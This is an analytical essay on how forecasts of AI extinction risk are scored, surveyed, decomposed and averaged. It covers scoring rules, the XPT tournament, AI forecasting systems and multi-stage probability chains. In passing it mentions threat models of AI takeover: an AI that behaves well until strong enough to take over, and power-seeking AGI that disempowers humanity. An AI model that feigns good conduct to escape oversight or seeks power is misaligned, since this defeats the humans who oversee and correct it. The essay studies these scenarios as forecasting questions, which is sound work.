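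The Brier and log scoring rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. Someone who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 for that forecast, and later successes can improve their average. Their log score is minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Metaculus uses the log score for this reason.

### What survival can show

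Neither rule works for extinction. Suppose Gita believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. If it does, nobody will be alive to score her forecast. If it doesn't, her Brier score will be p², where p is the probability she stated. Lower Brier scores are better, so whatever she believes, she gets the best score anyone could ever record by saying 0%, and the rule is no longer proper.

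The same problem affects comparisons between people. If humanity is alive in September 2036, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% will score worse than a forecast of 1%, which will score worse than a forecast of zero. Only extinction would reverse that order, and then nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Yet Hubinger might have been right about the danger, just as someone who survives a round of Russian roulette still ran a one in six risk.

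Surviving a decade would be only weak evidence for a lower estimate of extinction risk. Suppose someone thinks a 10% risk per decade and a 1% risk are equally likely. The chance of survival is 90% under the first estimate and 99% under the second, so after surviving the decade, their confidence in the 1% figure should rise from 50% to about 52%.

Humanity's much longer record of survival raises the problem of survivor selection, because only survivors can look back at a record. Imagine 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50% risk of extinction per century, and 1,000 safe ones, each with a 1% risk. After five centuries, historians on every inhabited planet will find an unbroken record of survival. That record is still evidence that their planet is safe, even though they could not have found any other, because far more of the safe planets will still be inhabited.

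A common reply imagines a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. He could not have observed his own death either, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. The imaginary planets support this reply, because about 31 of the dangerous ones and 951 of the safe ones would still have people, so 97% of the inhabited planets would be safe. But this result depends on starting with equal numbers of dangerous and safe planets, and nobody knows the equivalent starting odds for our own world. Philosophers still disagree about how much a survivor may infer.

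Smaller disasters largely avoid the problem because they leave witnesses. If wars that killed half of humanity were common, historians would know about some of them. The historical record also covers only hazards that people have already faced, which don't include superintelligence.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if nobody can score a forecast of extinction, people can't check it against the forecaster's record on other unlikely events either, because a track record can't expose someone who exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The accurate forecaster always reports the true probability, and the cautious one does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that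 the accurate forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and a trillion for the better Brier score.

These are rough orders of magnitude, and a fuller calculation gives somewhat larger numbers. Averages of many scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the accurate forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead when the number of questions each has answered reaches

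N ≈ 1.645² × V / d²

d is the accurate forecaster's expected lead per question, and V is the variance of the gap between the two forecasters' scores on one question. For the log score, d is about 0.000025, because the two differ on just 1% of questions and usually by very little. V is about 0.5, so N is about two billion. For the Brier score, N is about two trillion.

Almost all of this variance comes from luck, since one forecaster may get easier questions or more favorable outcomes than the other. If both answer the same questions, as in a tournament, they get identical scores on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels out. The number of questions needed then falls to around 100,000, and to around 1,000 if every question has a true probability below 1%.

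| Questions needed for a 95% chance of exposing the 1% floor | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The bottom row makes intuitive sense. If 1,000 events have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five will happen, whereas the cautious forecaster's answers imply ten. With so few events happening, the bell curve is only a rough approximation, but the task is clearly possible.

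Larger exaggerations are easier to expose. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would happen, but almost certainly none will. The scoring rules are therefore a smaller obstacle than finding 300 resolved questions that resemble extinction through AI closely enough for a mistake about them to count against a p(doom).

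Forecasters' track records contain few questions of this kind. Even for everyday events, Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one, and participants in the original superforecasting research project needed nine months to build such a record. There is some evidence that forecasters can handle small probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) uses data from a large geopolitical tournament, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes co-author Jeffrey Friedman as saying that forecasters generally gained most from precision when probabilities were very small. But his example was the difference between 5% and 2%. For much smaller chances, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* warns that people tend to treat an event as impossible until they are asked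 about it, and then give it too much weight.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the log score encourages inflated estimates. They argue that because it penalizes forecasters so heavily for dismissing something that happens, a person with only a vague idea of the risk should report the upper end of their range. As their footnote acknowledges, the best report is actually the mean. Someone who finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible should report 3.7%, although the middle value is 1%. The mean is also the right figure for weighing expected losses, so reporting it is not a distortion. But nine tenths of it comes from the 10%, and a track record would rarely show whether the forecaster was right to consider 10% as plausible as the lower values.

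### Scoring forecasters against one another

Researchers have tried to score forecasts without knowing the outcomes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The organisers can therefore pay the winners within days, even for questions about 2100 or human extinction.

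The method relies on forecasters expecting one another to look for the truth. If you expect the other team to study the question carefully, your best guess at their answer is the one you reach by studying it carefully yourself. But people could also coordinate on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their estimates match. They might all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, no forecaster would gain by being the only one to change their answer.

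Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. A forecaster can then win only by doing the work. She might still hold back something she thinks the other team doesn't know, so Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

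In their experiments, forecasters who used the method on questions with known outcomes were as accurate as those graded by an ordinary proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. In another study, highly accurate forecasters used the method to rank 13 US government policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19, and Karger and colleagues judge that the ranking holds up well in hindsight.

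The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement, which leads to the truth only if working harder on a question brings forecasters closer to the right answer. If everyone on both teams thinks a risk is 5% when it is really 0.05%, they all get perfect scores. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that studying AI risk makes people's estimates more accurate, since so little evidence bears on it. They also point out that once a tournament publishes its medians, later forecasters can predict one another by starting from those figures and changing them slightly. The estimates would then converge without anyone having learned anything. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves call such scores imperfect proxies, which deserve trust only where they are shown to work, for example by predicting observable outcomes.

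### A tournament on the end of the world

The largest test of these ideas on existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their numbers. The institute paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

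Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes combined, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives those for AI.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last row are AI specialists, and they disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction through AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the highest quarter of estimates started at only 1%.

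Months of argument changed few minds, despite the payments for persuasion. Some participants later blamed the format, in which people exchanged comments online and sometimes waited a week for a reply. One wanted live calls to explore the disagreements more deeply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk especially seriously.

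Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may mean that skilled forecasters see less danger. The result may also come partly from the measure, because people whose own views are close to the median will find the median easier to guess.

### What the short questions revealed

The tournament also included questions with early deadlines, so researchers could see whether the most accurate people held distinctive views about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI.

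In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an elite contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their logarithmic scores, where 0 is perfect, are −3.8 and −2.5, so both groups did poorly and the superforecasters did worse. Across this question and three about language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

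If the four questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But the same advances in language models probably caused all four results, so they are much weaker evidence than four separate successes. By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

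Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A score can therefore reveal little about people's judgment of small risks, since a formula that ignores all such risks can score well for years. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than the trend formula.

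Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction. A stronger correlation might still appear as more questions resolve, and it would be hard to detect in a group chosen for its ability. For now, comparing the groups' accuracy can't settle whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of p(doom). Informal comparisons don't help much either. A commenter on the institute's announcement said that some forecasters with outstanding records, including Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that this was a tiny and possibly biased sample.

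Most later forecasts of AI have had the same fault. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares predictions with 18 months of results. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

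The largest forecasting error in Todd's comparison concerns original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a breakthrough like this by the end of 2027. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

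Todd didn't apply a formal scoring rule across all these forecasts, and many of them depend on the same underlying trend, so they don't amount to a long record. They are still useful evidence about when AI will reach a superhuman threshold. They test Anna's 90% chance that somebody builds superhuman AI, but not her 60% chance that humanity survives if they do. The chance that somebody builds it can greatly affect a person's estimate of the total risk. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of extinction through AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, to 1%, when they assumed that AI would become roughly as capable as people by 2070. A superforecaster who was calm mainly because AI seemed slow now has a reason to be less calm, while one who expected people to control even very capable AI has much less reason to change their mind.

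### When the forecaster is a machine

AI systems have become good forecasters and could produce far more forecasts than people have time to make. The Forecasting Research Institute measures their progress on ForecastBench, a test of questions about future events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically clear difference between superforecasters and the best systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

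Half of the questions in the comparison are "dataset questions" about figures such as share prices, whose past values machines can quickly look up. The rest are "market questions" taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on them. But the institute's human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

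Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are substantial. *Not So Fast* complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. It also notes that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies the market would look highly skilled without having any judgment of its own. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked for this and found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August clearly beat the price it had received. The 527 included the superforecasters' median, so the test can't easily show independent judgment in people either.

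Even if AI or human forecasters clearly outperformed the other group, we wouldn't know whether their skill extends to predicting extinction. Scott Alexander thinks it is now nearly impossible to rank the best AI forecasters against the best human ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he points out that their records come mostly from short, simple questions, such as who will win an election, and that much less is known about how they handle long-term and very strange events. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. He still hoped for one, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views.

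The institute has nevertheless begun to ask AI systems about catastrophe. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), launched in September 2026, uses four leading models chosen by their scores on an index of general capability. Each week, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives these results for 10 September.

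| Type of catastrophe | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The individual models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median of the four estimates implies that the middle two both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. So three of the models roughly agreed, and all three were well above the 2% that the institute's expert panel gave for a similar question. But the models have learned from much of the same writing and can read the same published estimates, so they may agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

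AIRO's forecasts of large catastrophes are as hard to check as anyone else's. The chance of getting through a century without an AI catastrophe is 99% if the yearly risk is 0.01%, and still 90% if the risk is ten times as high, so a century without one would do little to show which estimate was right. Running the models every week doesn't make the forecasts quicker to check, because successive forecasts are mostly about the same future, but it can show what changes them. When each model assumed that AI capabilities would grow faster over the next six months than it had forecast, the combined forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

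### Whether smaller harms can stand in for larger ones

AIRO also covers measurable harms short of extinction, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If small AI disasters lead to large ones, forecasters' records on the small ones might be a reasonable substitute for the record they can never have on extinction. Astronomers made progress with asteroids this way.

Some of these smaller harms are also too rare to provide a quick test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills 100,000 people. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. This fivefold difference matters a great deal for policy, but ten years without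 such an epidemic would be 97% likely at the lower rate and 86% likely at the higher one. The evidence would favour the lower rate by ten to one only after about 190 years without such an epidemic.

Forecasts of more frequent incidents, such as cyberattacks, can be checked sooner, but the results may not show whose estimate of extinction is right, because people disagree about what such incidents imply. One person might see a series of AI accidents as proof that companies can't control their systems. Another might expect the accidents to lead to strict rules that make extinction less likely. Years without accidents would not reassure someone who fears that an AI system will behave well until it is strong enough to take over.

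Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose choosing groups of early warning signs before anyone knows the outcome. Each sign should be closely related to the long-term danger but only weakly related to the other signs, so that it adds new information. They doubt that anyone can forecast accurately decades ahead. They expect the most useful forecasters to be people who revise their short-range views quickly enough to guide small policy changes, which they think could save many lives even if good foresight extends only one to five years.

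To find signs that would settle the argument about extinction, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the concerned and sceptical groups studied by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds the most. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one point of the 20-point gap between the groups' estimates.

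## How wording, splitting and averaging change the figure

It is hard to find evidence that would bring the concerned and sceptical groups even one point closer together. Changing how people are asked for a probability is much easier and can move the answer further, as can breaking the question into steps or choosing a different kind of average.

### One survey, four questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 AI researchers gave in 2023. Most answered two questions about very bad outcomes. One question had three versions, and each person saw only one version. For the other, everyone had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and divide 100% among long-run impacts ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

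| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad impact, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

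Extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI can't be more likely than the same outcome from AI advances in general, because the general question includes it. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two versions, so no one gave both estimates. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 2022 survey had produced the same medians. Perhaps people find an outcome more likely when the question describes how it might come about.

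The question about extremely bad impacts assumes that the dangerous technology arrives, which should raise the answers, but its mean is the lowest of the four. Asking people to divide 100% among several outcomes may have lowered their answers by reminding them how many other futures were possible. Part of the gap could also be reasonable, since a researcher might think permanent disempowerment would not be extremely bad.

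Wording affected forecasts of progress too. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected human-level performance sooner than those surveyed 14 months earlier, by 13 years under one version of the question and 48 years under another. Grace and colleagues think such effects suggest that even a large group's average forecast is not an accurate guide.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out disempowerment, and their figure would have been three times as high if reporters had used the mean. The article itself objects that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead replies that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it.

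Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, which is normal for such a large survey but could have biased the results. In an extreme case, if everyone who didn't take part would have answered 1%, including them would lower the mean for the general question from 16.2% to about 3%.

### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of wording when it surveyed members of the public alongside its 2022 tournament. When people answered in percentages, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing some examples, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples included the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and of a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

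This experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the odds or the examples caused the effect. People commenting on the institute's announcement suggested testing them separately. One group could see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another could see odds for everyday events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

Neither median is a good measure of what the public believes. Someone with a vague sense that extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage, because it is the smallest whole number above zero, and may choose 1 in 10 million from a list of odds, because it is the smallest chance listed.

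An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If new wording lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 100, the tournament's 3% chance of extinction through AI would become 0.03%.

Grace and colleagues doubt that their respondents' estimates would drop so far, because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who are already worried may also spend more time thinking about the risk. An experiment that gave experts both formats would be better evidence.

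### A worried audience and a lower bar

An audience at Harvard gave a median about ten times as high as the researchers' 5% when asked nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a talk Soares gave about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range after it.

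People who go to hear a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more worried than most, but the question also differed. Kestin and Soares told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention, so the answers were conditional probabilities. Someone might put the risk at 50% without intervention and 10% with it, and the chance of intervention at 75%. Their overall figure would be 20%, but they would tick the box for 40–60%.

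The answer format also differed. The researchers could write any number, while the audience chose among seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%" and the middle one 40–60%. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose the same range as someone who thought it was 4%, and someone with no opinion may have been drawn to the middle range.

The boxes also exaggerated the effect of the talk. The median could only move a whole box at a time, so it rose by 20 points, even though 61% of the audience stayed in the same box and the mean rose by six points. Newcomers were the most likely to change their answers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure to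 report a higher risk after the talk.

A lower bar for catastrophe can raise the figures just as much. IDM, an Australian trade publication, describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk. Using the Delphi method, the experts rated the risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over several rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

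That sounds far more alarming than the LEAP panel's median of 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress, but someone could accept both sets of figures because the definitions of catastrophe differ. LEAP's catastrophe has to kill more than a tenth of humanity, while the MIT experts counted anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025 were already about a fifth of that $100 billion threshold.

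### When 241 machines agree

Language models' answers vary much less than people's. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question from the survey of AI researchers, word for word, five times at each reasoning level a model offered. The median estimate was 10%. The middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers ranged from 0% to 70%.

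Agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately. The models, like the four in AIRO, share much of their training text, which probably included the survey question and its published results. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and warns that they may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

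A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If n estimates are equally reliable and any two have errors with correlation ρ (rho), their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

241 models are equivalent to about two independent estimates if their correlation is 0.5, and to only about ten even if it is 0.1. Nobody can measure the real correlation, because that would require knowing the right answer.

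Some patterns are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7% at $0.03 per million input tokens (pieces of text) to 13.2% at $16. Newer models' estimates were also closer together. Kauk thinks capable models may have begun to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but the newer ones may just share more of their training data. He suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers keep published figures out of the training data.

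### Chains that shrink and lists that grow

Many people split the question into steps to try to estimate it more carefully. The best-known example for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which multiplies six conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. His result was about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, adapts his chain to a slightly different question. This question assumes that somebody builds AGI, has no deadline, and covers only catastrophes in which the AI is out of control. The essay's writer surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, with these results.

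| Step, if all the earlier ones happen | Pooled answer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 44.2% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 37.6% |
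| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 21.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 18.7% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance, yet the chain as a whole comes out below 19%. When the same people estimated the total directly, their pooled answer was 23.2%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the chain gave 29.6% and the direct question 39.1%. Splitting the question lowered both groups' figures by a fifth to a quarter.

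Yudkowsky thinks that long chains of stages regularly mislead people, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known case from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance, but he won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was too low, but there are good reasons to suspect the method.

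Splitting a story into more steps can make the final probability too low, partly because, as Carlsmith warned, people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If each of 12 steps really has a 99% chance, the chance of all 12 is 89%. Someone who never goes above 90% for a step would get at most 28%, or at most 12% if they split the same story into 20 steps.

People also forget to update their view of the world as they move along the chain. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each has a 20% chance of failing in a well-run world and an 80% chance in a badly run one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the first safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. Its failure is evidence of a badly run world, so the chance that the second fails rises to 68%. If the second fails too, the chance for the third rises to 76%. The chance that all three fail is therefore 26%, about twice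 the 12.5% that comes from multiplying three 50% chances together.

The usual reply is that these are mistakes in using a chain, not faults in the chain itself. If every probability takes the earlier steps into account, the product is correct however many steps there are. Splitting also shows where people disagree, which a direct estimate would hide. In the survey of 42 people, the experts' answers were close to everyone's on most steps, but the experts gave a 76% chance that a dangerous AGI would disempower humanity, compared with 57% for the whole group. Anyone worried about the fallacy can compare the product with a direct estimate and treat a large gap as a reason to re-examine both.

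A chain covers only one route to catastrophe, however. If there are several independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Adding routes can only raise this total. Ten routes at 5% each give 40%. Someone reluctant to put any route below 1% could reach about the same figure by thinking of 50 far-fetched ones.

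In the MIT study, experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for five of the 24 risks and above 5% for the rest, even assuming that people would adopt cost-effective precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 77%. But many of them overlap. A cyberattack could also be a case of "dangerous capabilities", and a race between companies could make several other risks more likely. If one underlying event would cause all of the catastrophes, the chance of at least one might be only a little above 10%.

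Soares has argued that AI risk is closer to a list of separate routes to disaster than to a single chain of steps, because many things must go right for humanity to survive. The conclusion can reverse depending on which outcome is assumed to need many steps. If doom requires six steps with an 80% chance each, its probability is 26%, but if survival requires six such steps, the probability of doom is 74%. An analyst could try both versions and look for the assumptions that make them disagree.

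### Three ways to average five opinions

Even people who agree on the question and the method must decide how to combine their answers. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 0.01%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The mean of their answers is 15.4%, while the median is 5%.

Some forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 60% chance has odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. To pool n forecasts, multiply their odds together and take the nth root, then turn the result back into a probability:

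G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = G / (1 + G)

For the five forecasters, G is about 0.028 and the pooled probability is 2.7%. The same five forecasts therefore give a headline figure of 15%, 5% or 3%, depending on the method. The three methods also respond differently when one person's forecast becomes more extreme.

| The five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
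|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 15.4% | 5% | 2.7% |
| The lowest falls to one in a million | 15.4% | 5% | 1.1% |
| The highest rises to 95% | 22.4% | 5% | 4.5% |

The mean is very sensitive to people who are almost certain of doom, but it barely changes if a sceptic says one in a million instead of one in 10,000. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both extremes. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the answers at either end are, which limits the influence of careless answers but also of well-informed people in the minority.

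An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. For example, two people put the probability of doom at 1% and 50%, then see evidence that is ten times as likely if doom is coming as if it is not. Their estimates rise to 9% and 91%, and the geometric mean of odds is 50%. Pooling their original estimates and then applying the evidence also gives 50%. The order matters with the arithmetic mean, because averaging after the evidence gives 50%, while averaging before it gives 25.5%, which the evidence then raises to 77%.

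The method breaks down when someone answers 0%, because multiplying by zero makes the pooled probability zero whatever the others answer. Analysts have to replace the zero, and the result can depend heavily on the value they choose. If the most sceptical of the five forecasters had said 0%, replacing it with 1% would give a pooled estimate of 6.6%, and replacing it with one in a million would give 1.1%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* replaces 0% with 1% and 100% with 99%, so an answer of 99.9% is treated as more confident than an answer of 100%.

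A less obvious flaw of medians is that they can be inconsistent with one another. Three people might divide the future into extinction, disempowerment and a good outcome, each giving 90% to a different outcome and 5% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome would then be 5%, so the medians would add up to 15%. The means would be about 33% each and add up to 100%. Multiplying or adding survey medians can therefore produce a figure that no respondent would accept.

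### "Dissolving" the risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* combines a chain with an unusual average to get a risk of 1.6% from the same survey answers that gave 18.7% in the table of steps. Its method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. They argued that the average number of civilisations can be high even if there is a good chance of none. If a coin toss decided between 10 billion civilisations and zero, the average would be five billion, but it would not be surprising to find none.

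The essay applied this to AI by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the six answers. It repeated this 5,000 times, treating each product as the risk in one possible world. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

The results tend towards low risks because a high answer in a chain can't cancel a low one. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. If the next answer is 10%, the product falls to 1.3%, and even a final answer of 100% can't raise it.

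The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 worlds, while the ordinary mean of the risk in those worlds is almost 10%. The essay concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds. One reason to think it doesn't is that if 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

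A simpler example makes the objection clearer. A hiker reaches a rope bridge made by one of two builders, but has no idea which. The careful builder's bridges collapse for 1% of the hikers who cross them, and the careless builder's for 49%. The hiker's chance of falling is the mean, 25%, because if many hikers crossed knowing just as little, a quarter of them would fall. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which is too low.

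The writer's main claim still holds despite this objection. An overall risk of 25% describes neither bridge, and a hiker who knows only that number might not think to find out who built the bridge, which is the most useful thing to do. The writer likewise recommends more research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. He or she identifies the chance that a dangerous AI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity as the most informative step to study.

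It is less clear that the 5,000 products represent possible worlds. They are random mixtures of people's opinions, and the mixing lowers the mean. If an optimist gives 30% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 90% to each, their own totals are 0.07% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. Choosing one of their answers at random for each step gives products with a mean of 4.7%, because most of the mixtures contain several of the optimist's low answers. Respondents who worry about one step may well worry about the others too, and random mixing removes that pattern.

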